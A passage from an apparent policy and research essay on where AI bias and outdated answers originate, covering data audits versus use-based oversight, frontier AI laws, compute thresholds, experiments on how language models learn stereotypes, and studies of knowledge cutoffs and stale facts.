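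An investigator can run the screener as often as they like, changing one detail of an application each time and comparing the scores, even though nobody can work out what it will do by reading its code. No court can make a manager decide the same case again with a different name on the application. The training algorithm is also a source of evidence, because somebody had to tell it explicitly what to predict. If a firm chose salespeople by predicted revenue, a court can ask whether that was a reasonable goal. Investigators can then try to establish whether a gap between groups comes from the goal, the inputs or the screening rule, or from differences outside the process, such as worse schools.

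All this requires more than the finished model, however. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make companies keep every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and open it to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their paper is often useful to people who favour testing models, but it argues for keeping the data as well.

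It also warns against simply cleaning the data. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. If a college deletes race from its records, the bias stays in the letters. Only an algorithm with access to race can detect that these students go on to earn better grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it. Discrimination law often discourages using race in this way.

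A chatbot is harder to test than a screener because it writes prose instead of giving a score, and it may word the same answer differently each time. A tester would therefore need many pairs of claims that differ only in the names to tell bias from chance.

### Representative for a purpose

The use-first view rests on the point that data can be representative only for a stated purpose. *A Non-Expert's Introduction to Data Ethics for Mathematicians* (2022) tells researchers to ask whether a dataset is suitably representative "for the problem under study", and warns that they often borrow datasets collected for a different problem. LeCun's example of pictures of people in Senegal illustrates this, since they would be a poor basis for a photo app in Norway but a good one for an app in Dakar.

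Stinson discusses police records in similar terms. A file on everyone convicted of a crime can be a complete record of convictions, but it is a skewed sample of the people who commit crimes, because police officers and judges choose whom to stop, whom to suspect and whose testimony to believe. A ministry could safely use the file to count prison sentences, but a police force that used the same file, unchanged, to predict who will offend would partly be predicting whom the police tend to arrest.

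The purpose also determines whether the data should have the same proportions as the public. If one enquiry in a thousand concerns the rare lung-disease payment, a representative sample of 5,000 enquiries contains about five about that payment. Such a sample is ideal for estimating how many staff the office needs on the phones, but five cases are far too few to teach a chatbot the rules of the payment. For that purpose, the office should deliberately collect more of them.

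A serious problem with auditing a general-purpose model's data is that the auditor can't know all the ways the model will be used. Apertus, the Swiss model, now translates documents for a canton, helps a newsroom and answers questions about Zurich. An auditor of its pretraining data in 2025 would have had to judge the data against uses that nobody had yet chosen.

Some harms appear only in use, even when the data and the rule are both sound. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire teachers, and classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks later than the others. The overwhelming majority of pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson once supervised a university exam where alphabetical order had also put nearly 80 Asian students in one hall, but it did them no harm because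 the hall was as good as the others. As Stinson puts it, "The task is critical." The surnames in Toronto were accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the harm.

People can also add bias when they act on a model's output. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is* (2021) describes judges in Kentucky who received a program's recommendations on bail. When the program recommended granting bail, the judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An auditor could have approved both the data and the program and missed this. *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, written in response to the argument between LeCun and Gebru, imagines a lending system built on unbiased data and predicts that lenders' use of it would still cause problems.

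Still, some flaws don't depend on the purpose. The Kaggle patient records whose origin nobody could establish are unfit for any clinical model, and last year's carer's rate is wrong in any chatbot that gives it as current. Overseeing use first also puts much of the work on organisations that have little expertise and cannot change the pretraining of the model they bought. The policy researcher Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that rules on uses can easily become onerous, and that even good ones are not enough for the most advanced systems.

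### Rules for the largest developers

Millions of people publish web pages, but only a few companies train the most advanced general-purpose models, which lawmakers call frontier models. Ball calls frontier development "relatively legible to the law" because officials can identify the developers without a large new bureaucracy. Current frontier rules take advantage of this. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that they place duties on the developer once a training run is complete and treat the trained model as the thing to regulate.

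The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above a set compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer of a model with that label must evaluate its systemic risks, act to reduce them and report serious incidents (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law, in force since 1 January 2026, as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and it protects whistleblowers (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). According to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, the heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must report a critical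 safety incident within 15 days. Frontier developers below that threshold need to publish only a less demanding transparency report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

California therefore looks at the company as well as the model, which is the direction Ball recommends. He thinks a model is a poor unit for regulation because developers now change its weights almost weekly. A rule for the whole company could also cover its research practices and the models it uses only internally.

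None of this would do much for the people who use the benefits chatbot. SB 53 addresses risks such as the creation of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Caputo finds the same emphasis in frontier rules generally, which leave bias and discrimination to laws on particular sectors, such as housing and consumer protection. An outdated carer's rate would hardly count as a systemic risk or a critical safety incident, even if it cost thousands of families money. Ball's own proposal, a voluntary scheme in which private bodies certify developers, also puts physical harm and loss of property first. He would allow lawmakers to add algorithmic bias, but certified companies would then get some protection from civil rights claims. Frontier rules are evidence that governments can single out a few developers and give them duties, but so far those duties hardly cover biased or outdated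 answers.

### Cheaper models and compute thresholds

The advantage of having few developers to watch may not last. In January 2025, when Caputo was writing, leading companies were reportedly disappointed with the results of ever larger pretraining runs and had begun to improve their models in other ways. One was "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it answers. A limit on training compute doesn't cover that computation, and Caputo expected more companies to be able to build frontier models if pretraining mattered less.

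Ansari, writing in September 2026, treats the shift as established. In his example, an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if the model samples many answers or reasons at length. The three threshold regimes he compares, in the EU, the United States and the UK, impose no duties based on the compute a model uses to answer.

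Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect cheap models to catch up even without reasoning. They start from a formula for a model's loss (L), which measures how badly it predicts text, given the compute (C) used to train it:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of whatever loss remains above that floor, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the last. Suppose one developer multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year while another always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8), so the second developer's $1,000 buys almost four times as much effective compute each year as the year before. The first developer pulls ahead initially. With these values, the gap is widest after a little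 over three years, then shrinks as both models approach the floor.

The formula describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether it holds for models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) or on their own synthetic data, and developers now rely heavily on both. The paper's evidence from real models is also mixed. Models sold at a fixed low price had moved much closer to the best models, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the best ones seemed steady or growing.

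If cheap models keep improving, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable ones. Ball points to the opposite problem, that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover many smaller firms that lack the means to comply. Both can happen together, because what a fixed number of operations can produce, and who can afford it, change every year. California's legislature anticipated part of this in its finding, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

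Ansari replies that thresholds are still useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, as long as regulators don't rely on them alone. For bias and outdated answers, a better reply is that no threshold is needed. A hiring rule can cover small and large models alike, and a test with swapped names works on both. The spread of cheap models therefore weakens the case for watching a few developers and strengthens the case for duties on users. But regulators would then have to check thousands of employers and offices instead of a handful of companies.

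### Testing after the money is spent

Supporters of data oversight can object that a tester gets the model only after its developer has paid to train it. If the tester then finds a bias from pretraining, a company with a release date will probably patch the model and hope the patch works, rather than pay to retrain it.

Developers can test earlier than that, though. The Apertus team trained small models to compare datasets before the full training run, and it could have tested those models for bias as well as for benchmark scores. Such a trial checks the data and a model at the same time. It would not replace a test of the final version, because compression alone can change a model's behaviour considerably.

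Many faults also arise after the developer has chosen the data. For example, Parliament may raise the carer's rate after training, a supplier may compress the model to save money, or judges may start ignoring some of its recommendations. Only a late test can find these faults, so its lateness is not a reason to spend the money on data audits instead.

The objection also assumes that the developer does the testing. The benefits office chooses a ready-made model and doesn't pay for pretraining. Before it signs a contract and spends most of the money, it can give each candidate model the same hundred claims with the names swapped. That test may also be the only check available to it, since few suppliers would let the office read their training data.

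## How much of a model's bias comes from its data

The June 2020 argument over whether bias is a data problem relied mostly on examples, such as the Obama photograph. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers can change a model's training data and keep everything else the same, or keep the data and change something else. The experiments so far suggest that much of a model's bias starts in its data, but that it is hard to predict which change to the data would remove it.

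### How a model learns that nurses are women

Suppose that 70% of the sentences about nurses in a language model's training data continue with "she" and 30% with "he". Each time the model predicts a word, the training program applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, the average penalty is

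−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q is 0.7. With natural logarithms, it is 0.61 at that point, compared with 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.76 when q is 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion in the text, whatever the proportion in hospitals, even if nobody has written that nurses are women.

Yahia and colleagues looked for this kind of learning in real models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as a sentence that calls people in Italy lazy and another that calls them diligent. They then counted how often the words occurred near each other in samples of the models' training text, and calculated a standard measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

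PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Here P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is how often they appear within 40 words of each other. If the words appear together four times as often as they would by chance, the PMI is 2. The researchers subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy", and did the same for the other pairs.

Before training, these differences were unrelated to which sentence a model gave a higher probability, but a relation was present from the 2,000th training step onwards. Where the text linked a group more strongly to the stereotype, the model tended to give the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. This held for OLMo 2 and Pythia, two models with a billion parameters each. It is only a correlation, though, and words that often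 occur together may also share other features that affect the model's output.

### From 70% to 100%

A trained model produces a probability for each possible next word, and a separate program then picks one. Developers usually control the choice with a setting called temperature (T), which changes each probability pᵢ as follows:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are, so the model writes "she" for 70% of nurses. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the likeliest word, and every nurse is "she". The same thing happens with other proportions:

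| Share of "she" in the text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | a tie |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's output is more one-sided than its training data. An auditor who counted the pronouns used for nurses in the training text would find 70% female pronouns whatever the model's temperature setting, and could not tell from that how often, if at all, users will meet male nurses in its answers. Developers have good reason to choose a low temperature, since it makes answers more consistent, but it can also remove from the output a minority that the data includes.

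The example also shows why "how much comes from the data" has no simple answer. Relative to an even split, the data alone moves the output 20 points, to 70%. A temperature of 0.5 alone has no effect, because an even split stays even. Together they move the output 34 points. Balancing the text would remove all 34 points, while raising the temperature to 1 instead would remove only 14. The shares attributed to the data and the temperature don't add up to 100%, because the temperature amplifies a skew that comes from the data.

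The baseline for measuring bias is a choice. In a country where 90% of nurses are women, text that refers to nurses as "she" 70% of the time understates the share of women, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 brings the model's output closer to the actual share.

### The first 7% of pretraining

Yahia and colleagues also traced when models acquire their biases. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. One of their two main tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences. One pair consists of a remark about old people being unable to learn new tricks and the same remark about young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no overall preference.

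The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 46.1% before any training, 54.9% after 10,000 steps (about half a percent of its pretraining) and 58.1% after 6.8% of its pretraining. It ended pretraining at 59.7% and had the same score after post-training. Almost nine tenths of the total rise therefore came in the first 7% of pretraining. The larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia also acquired most of their bias early, at about the time they were learning to handle ordinary language.

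The first 7% of the text contains much the same stereotypes as the rest, because developers normally shuffle their data. The model picks them up early because it learns common patterns fast. If a developer cleaned only that first portion, the model would probably learn the same associations a little later.

To see whether post-training changes anything inside a model, the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of the word that names the group, such as "Italy". This weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original activity at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back. Finally, they repeated the restoration with activity from the other version of the model, putting the post-trained assistant's activity into the pretrained model and vice versa. The two versions were almost interchangeable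 for this purpose. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, the results at the main point of comparison differed by no more than 0.024 from those obtained with a model's own activity.

The strength of the preference did change somewhat during post-training. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and by 9.7% in Qwen2.5. It fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2, although that fall could be due to chance.

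### Twenty-five recipes

If bias comes from pretraining text, different text should produce different amounts of it. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with a billion parameters each that differed only in which text collections the developers used, in what proportions and with what filters. On StereoSet, one of the researchers' main tests, all 25 models rated the stereotypical option as more likely than the anti-stereotypical one more than half the time, in 59.4% to 63.7% of cases.

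The scores don't follow an obvious pattern. A model trained on the Dolma collection scored 61.0% and one trained on DCLM scored 61.9%, but one trained on a mixture of a quarter Dolma and three quarters DCLM scored 63.5%. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus (a mixture called Falcon+CC) and lowered it by 1.9 points for DCLM. Removing Reddit posts from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

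Some of this may be noise. The researchers also tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that had the same training data and differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Their scores spanned 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.9 on StereoSet. The surprising mixture was only 1.6 points above DCLM, and each recipe had a single training run, so another seed might have reversed the order. On CrowS-Pairs, the standard deviation was 1.8 points across the 25 recipes and 1.2 across the ten seeds. Scores therefore varied only about 1.5 times as much across recipes as across seeds, though the models in the two comparisons were of different sizes.

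Scores for a single type of bias can vary even more between seeds, but chance could explain the spread. For stereotypes about physical appearance, scores ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs on that subject, so the 19.4-point gap amounts to 14 pairs. If ten models decided each pair by tossing a slightly weighted coin, their scores would spread about as far. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how seeds affect prejudice, though it is a good reason to distrust a bias score from a single training run.

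Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining and that developers shouldn't rely on post-training. Their own comparison gives this advice limited support, because none of the 25 recipes removed the bias. The best one kept only the 3% of DCLM that a classifier for educational pages ranked highest. The resulting model scored 52.0% on CrowS-Pairs, which is within the margin of error of 50%, but 60.0% on StereoSet.

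The two findings are compatible, since we can know when a model learns something without knowing how to prevent it. The recipes' makers wanted to find out which text produces capable models, not to reduce stereotypes, and all the recipes draw heavily on the same English-language web. Comparing them shows that ordinary curation has little effect on bias, but not what would happen if someone removed the stereotypes. Nor does the comparison show that post-training is the wrong stage to intervene, since a method aimed directly at stereotypes has reduced them in finished models. None of the failed attempts, before or after pretraining, targeted a particular bias.

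### Changing the text and training again

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues developed a more direct test in *Rewriting History* (2025). They take a saved checkpoint of a model, alter the text it was trained on next, and repeat that stretch of training. If the new version behaves differently from one retrained on the original text, the alteration must be the cause.

In one experiment, researchers asked OLMo 2 whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as one where a developer argues with a designer because "she" disliked the design. They picked professions for which the model answered correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrongly when it didn't. In the next stretch of training data, they found the documents that mentioned those professions and swapped the stereotypical pronouns for the opposite ones. After retraining, the gap in accuracy shrank in models with 1 billion and 7 billion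 parameters, both for professions associated with men and for those associated with women.

This supports the claim that text causes the bias more strongly than a correlation would. However, the researchers retrained the smaller model for only 500 steps and the larger one for 150, both very early in pretraining. The bias seems likely to return once the models go back to unaltered text, but they did not test this. Another problem is that swapping every pronoun changes those that refer to somebody else in the document, and it would turn a true account of a particular man into a false one.

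The benefits office could try something similar with its case notes. If it randomly shuffled the claimants' names in the training copy, the word "evasive" would no longer appear more often with foreign names than with others. The office would not have to delete any notes or change its real records. The chatbot could still learn the prejudice through proxies such as a claimant's street, so the office would have to shuffle those too or test for them.

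Another experiment in the same paper suggests that removing the sentences that express a bias would not be enough to prevent it. To stop a model from learning facts such as the capital of France, the researchers first replaced all documents in a stretch of training data that mentioned both names, such as France and Paris. Accuracy fell, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if the model had always given the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was between 17% and 44% of the documents. A model apparently also learns from text that mentions France and Paris separately, or draws on earlier training data. If stereotypes work the same way, an auditor who deleted every sentence linking nurses to women would leave part of the cause in place.

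### Pretraining is more than its data

Two further studies separate the effects of pretraining from those of the data that developers add later. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing a larger budget when the question first mentions a high figure. The researchers finetuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both models' instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination, and scored each resulting model on all 32 biases.

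They then tested whether these lists were more alike among models with the same pretraining or among those with the same instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 if the groups are perfectly separate and around 0 if they overlap completely. Grouping by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and grouping at random 0.014. Pretraining clearly mattered more, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart, on average, than models with the same pretraining. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

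The biases were not always visible before instruction training. One score measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the pretrained T5 scored −0.03 and the pretrained OLMo 0.04, which is almost no bias. After training on their original instruction data, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model were still biased in that model's usual direction. Pretraining seems to have determined the direction of the bias, while instruction training determined its size.

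The experiment shows that something in pretraining matters more than the instruction data, but it doesn't prove that the pretraining data was responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. This distinction is easy to miss, and it matters for anyone who wants to oversee data first.

*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025) compared datasets and pretrained models for sentiment analysis in Bengali, in which a model rates how positive a text is. The researchers found 19 public datasets and used each to train two existing models: mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali. They then gave the 38 resulting models pairs of sentences that differed only in a sign of somebody's identity.

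Some of the signs were as subtle as the word for water, which Bengalis usually call *pani* in Bangladesh and *jol* in India. One model rated the statement that water is an important part of the environment at 0.98 out of 1 with *pani* and at 0.11 with *jol*.

Overall, 61% of the models gave higher scores to sentences about men and 24% to sentences about women. For religion, 61% favoured Muslim identities and 24% Hindu ones, and for nationality, 50% favoured Bangladeshis and 26% Indians. These percentages show how many models leaned each way but don't measure how strongly. The gender test used more than 25,000 pairs of sentences, enough to make even a tiny average difference statistically significant.

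No dataset was free of bias, and some that did well on one kind of identity did badly on another. But the pretrained model also made a difference. When Das and colleagues looked only at whether a model labelled a sentence positive or negative, the label was consistently related to gender in nine of the 38 models. Eight of those were built on mBERT and one on BanglaBERT, although both had been trained on the same 19 datasets. An auditor who approved a dataset after testing it with BanglaBERT could easily be wrong about its effect on mBERT. Here too, the two pretrained models differ in more than the text they were pretrained on, so the result doesn't show whether mBERT's data or its design caused the difference.

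### Biased data or biased programmers

Das and colleagues also asked the datasets' makers about their gender, religion and nationality, and found no significant link between these traits and the models' biases. The makers of only 12 of the 19 datasets replied, and most of them were Muslim men from Bangladesh, so there was little variety to compare.

An earlier and larger experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), tested a similar question with about 400 engineers. Most came from a machine learning course at a large university, and the rest were freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's results in a mathematics test from the kind of information they would put in a job application. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 people whose real results they knew, which produced about 8.2 million predictions.

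The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- The first received data with a realistic flaw, in that some kinds of people were less likely to be in the sample.
- The second received data without this flaw.
- The third received the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw.

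The biased predictions came mostly from the flawed data. About a third of the benefit of better data, however, came from the engineers who received it. They spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to bonuses, presumably because extra work produced better results. Comparing finished models trained on good and bad data can therefore exaggerate the direct effect of the data by including the effect of this extra work.

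Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But errors in two men's programs were more likely to coincide, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's improved accuracy. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most didn't, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

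This experiment is the clearest evidence that data matters more than the people who write the code. The evidence is about unrepresentative data, because the scores in the flawed sample were correct but some people were missing from it. The experiment also didn't test one of the most important decisions a developer makes, which is what to predict. Everybody had to predict a test result, and that was the right choice.

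*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program was supposed to find the sickest people, but it had been built to predict how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

Caring for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than caring for white patients with the same illnesses, largely because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores. Among patients who scored at the level for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected for extra help, but would have made up 46.5% without the disparity.

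This case supports both sides of the data dispute. The low costs reflected unequal treatment, so the data recorded an injustice. But the figures were accurate, and an auditor checking them against the bills would have found no errors. The records also contained the patients' diagnoses. When the researchers and the program's maker left the records unchanged but tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%. A data auditor could have caught the problem only by asking what the hospital wanted the cost figures for.

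### Small models and pairs of sentences

The experiments on language models used models that are small by commercial standards. The largest that Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. Those in the recipe comparison had 1 billion and were trained on 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the number used to train Apertus. Researchers chose these models because their makers publish the training data and checkpoints. The most widely used assistants come from companies that publish neither, and these assistants go through much more post-training. It is unknown whether that extra training also leaves stereotypes almost unchanged.

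A second weakness is that the tests compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, whereas people use an assistant for its answers. An assistant might still give the stereotyped sentence a higher probability even after learning to answer that it can't judge a stranger by nationality. Its CrowS-Pairs score would barely change, although its users would be better off. Yahia and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice test, but the early checkpoints tended to choose the same letter whatever the question, which made their scores useless.

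Test sets can also be biased. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that the backgrounds of the people who write test sentences can influence those sentences, and that most of the tests are only in English. In the figures published by Yahia and colleagues, OLMo 2 preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion before any training, when it could not have known any stereotypes. The wording of the sentences must have produced that score, perhaps because one version tends to contain longer words. By the end of pretraining, the score had risen to 43%. It is more plausible that the model was learning the stereotypes, and that 50% is the wrong neutral point for those pairs, than that it started out strongly biased against religious stereotypes and became fairer by reading the web, as a literal reading of the scores would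 suggest.

Audits of deployed models can measure bias in what users receive, but an auditor who sees only the finished product can't tell whether that bias came from the training text, the model's design or a setting. To find out for a large model, its developer would have to train several copies from scratch, some on the usual text and others on a version rewritten throughout to weaken one chosen stereotype, with a few different random seeds for each version. The developer would then give copies of both kinds the same post-training, repeat this with a second kind of post-training, and test all the resulting assistants at the temperature customers use, on realistic tasks such as assessing the same benefit claim under different names.

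If the gap between the names closed with the rewritten text but not with the usual text, whichever kind of post-training was used, the data would be the main cause of that bias. If post-training closed the gap whichever text the model was trained on, the origin of the bias would matter much less to users. Few developers would pay for that many full training runs, but they could run the experiment on models of, for example, 1, 7 and 30 billion parameters and see whether the effect of the rewriting grows or shrinks with size.

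## Why models give outdated answers and what corrects them

An outdated answer is easier to trace than a biased one, because people can usually look up the right answer and when it changed. If the benefits chatbot gives last year's carer's rate, there are three likely causes. Parliament may have raised the rate after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the training data didn't include the new figure. The training data may include the new figure but have far more pages that give the old one. Or the chatbot may have looked up an old leaflet and repeated it. An auditor of the training data could find only the second cause.

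### Where a model's knowledge stops

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date for a model. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested how well these dates match what models can answer in *LLMLagBench*. From about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, they selected 1,713 questions with answers that were hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. They put the questions to 35 models and had another model score each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. They then used an algorithm to look for dates when each tested model's scores dropped abruptly.

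xAI's Grok-4 came close to what a user would expect from a published cutoff. Its scores averaged 1.67 for events up to November 2024, the cutoff xAI had stated, and it declined to answer 77% of questions about events in 2025. Anthropic gave January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but that model's scores fell twice. They averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. A user who relied on the published date would not have known that the model was weaker on the last two years before it.

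GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its scores dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 at September 2023. It declined only 32% of the questions about later events, and most of its answers to the rest were wrong. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with several partial cutoffs went through several stages of training on data of different ages. That is plausible, but the results allow another explanation. Eleven of the 35 models, from nine companies, had their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of data collection in the same week. They may have used the same web source, which has less material after that point, or the questions may become harder then. Grok-4 and GPT-4o had no such drop, so harder questions are probably not the whole explanation.

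A training cutoff can affect workplace safety advice. Researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on less protective American thresholds and gave no sign of uncertainty. The EU had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, five months after the last drop in the model's scores. An auditor who had read all the training data up to that drop would not have found the new limit, because it did not yet exist.

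### Newer facts outnumbered by older text

A model can also give an old answer even when the new one is in its training data. Suppose that of 1,000 sentences in the data that name a town's mayor, 900 name the previous mayor and 100 name the current one, who took office a year ago. As with the nurses and their pronouns, the model learns these proportions, so when a question doesn't specify a date, it names the previous mayor about 90% of the time, or every time at a very low temperature.

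Now suppose 65 of those sentences carry the date 2024, and 5 of them name the previous mayor and 60 the present one. Adding "as of 2024" to the question makes those 65 sentences the relevant ones:

P(present mayor) = 100 / 1,000 = 10%

P(present mayor | 2024) = 60 / 65 ≈ 92%

The date reverses the answer without any change to the data or the model. The effect will usually be weaker in a real model, which doesn't look up sentences and count them, and may connect dates with names only loosely. Waiting for new text to accumulate is a slow remedy. If the local press produces 100 such sentences a year, the present mayor needs another eight years in office to match the previous mayor's total.

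In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that real training data can be this lopsided toward older text, even in models whose developers included a recent copy of the source. They studied early open models, using monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's versions each model predicted best. They called that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in its training data were versions from before 2023.

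One reason models gave outdated answers was that each new Common Crawl archive contains many old pages. Another was that deduplication programs missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Falcon's web dataset excluded wikipedia.org but still contained copies of Wikipedia pages from other websites. By contrast, models trained on the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of its Wikipedia copy, because its developers had deliberately included that copy three times. Removing the duplicates, a routine cleaning step, made the effective cutoff earlier.

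These models are old, and developers may have improved their filters since. But many still use training data from Common Crawl, as the makers of Apertus did.

### What a date in the question can recover

Cheng and colleagues compared versions of whole pages, while Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, used single facts to test how often a model favours an old fact even though it can produce the new one. They took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. A program checked that the previous holder had served at least 180 days and that the successor had taken over within 60 days of the end of that term, but no person had yet checked a sample by hand.

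The researchers tested four open models that had not been trained as assistants. They asked each model who held the post, first without a date and then "as of" a date in the new holder's term, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two names. They counted a record as a conflict if

P(old name | question) > P(new name | question)

and

P(new name | question with date) > P(old name | question with date)

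To exclude names a model had hardly learned, they also calculated the rate using only records where the new name got a probability of at least about 5% per token when the question included a date. This left between 28% and 66% of the records, depending on the model. They then tried two other prompts on the conflicts among these records. One put a short date before the question, and the other told the model to answer with the current fact.

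| Model | Conflicts among the remaining records | New name after a short date | New name after "give the current fact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The 61% to 81% in the third column is easy to overrate because the researchers had selected records where one wording of the date changed the answer, so another wording could be expected to change it often too. These conflicts made up only 2.4% to 7.3% of all 8,746 records. The models preferred the old name in 53% to 54% of all records, so a date left most of the outdated answers unchanged. Adding the date raised Llama's preference for the new name only from 46% to 50.5% of all records. Many of the posts are obscure, and the models had probably seen little or nothing about the new holder.

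Conflicts were more common for heads of state, reaching 23.5% of those records in Llama. Of the 1,287 records that were a conflict for at least one model, only six were a conflict for all four, so an overseer can't draw up a list of risky facts with one model and use it for the others.

Hossain and colleagues did not count how often each name appeared in the training text, so they offer the larger amount of older text only as a possible explanation for the outdated answers. Their result also depends on comparing two supplied names. When the models wrote freely, neither adding a date nor any other method consistently produced the new name. The researchers did not test the assistant versions that most people use. A user can still easily add a date. Telling a model to be up to date is less useful, perhaps because writers mention the year much more often than they use the phrase "most up-to-date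 fact".

### Old documents that override correct answers

Retrieval is the usual remedy for old training data, but it can also make a correct answer wrong. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official advice or rules were reversed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended four decades of courts deferring to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine.

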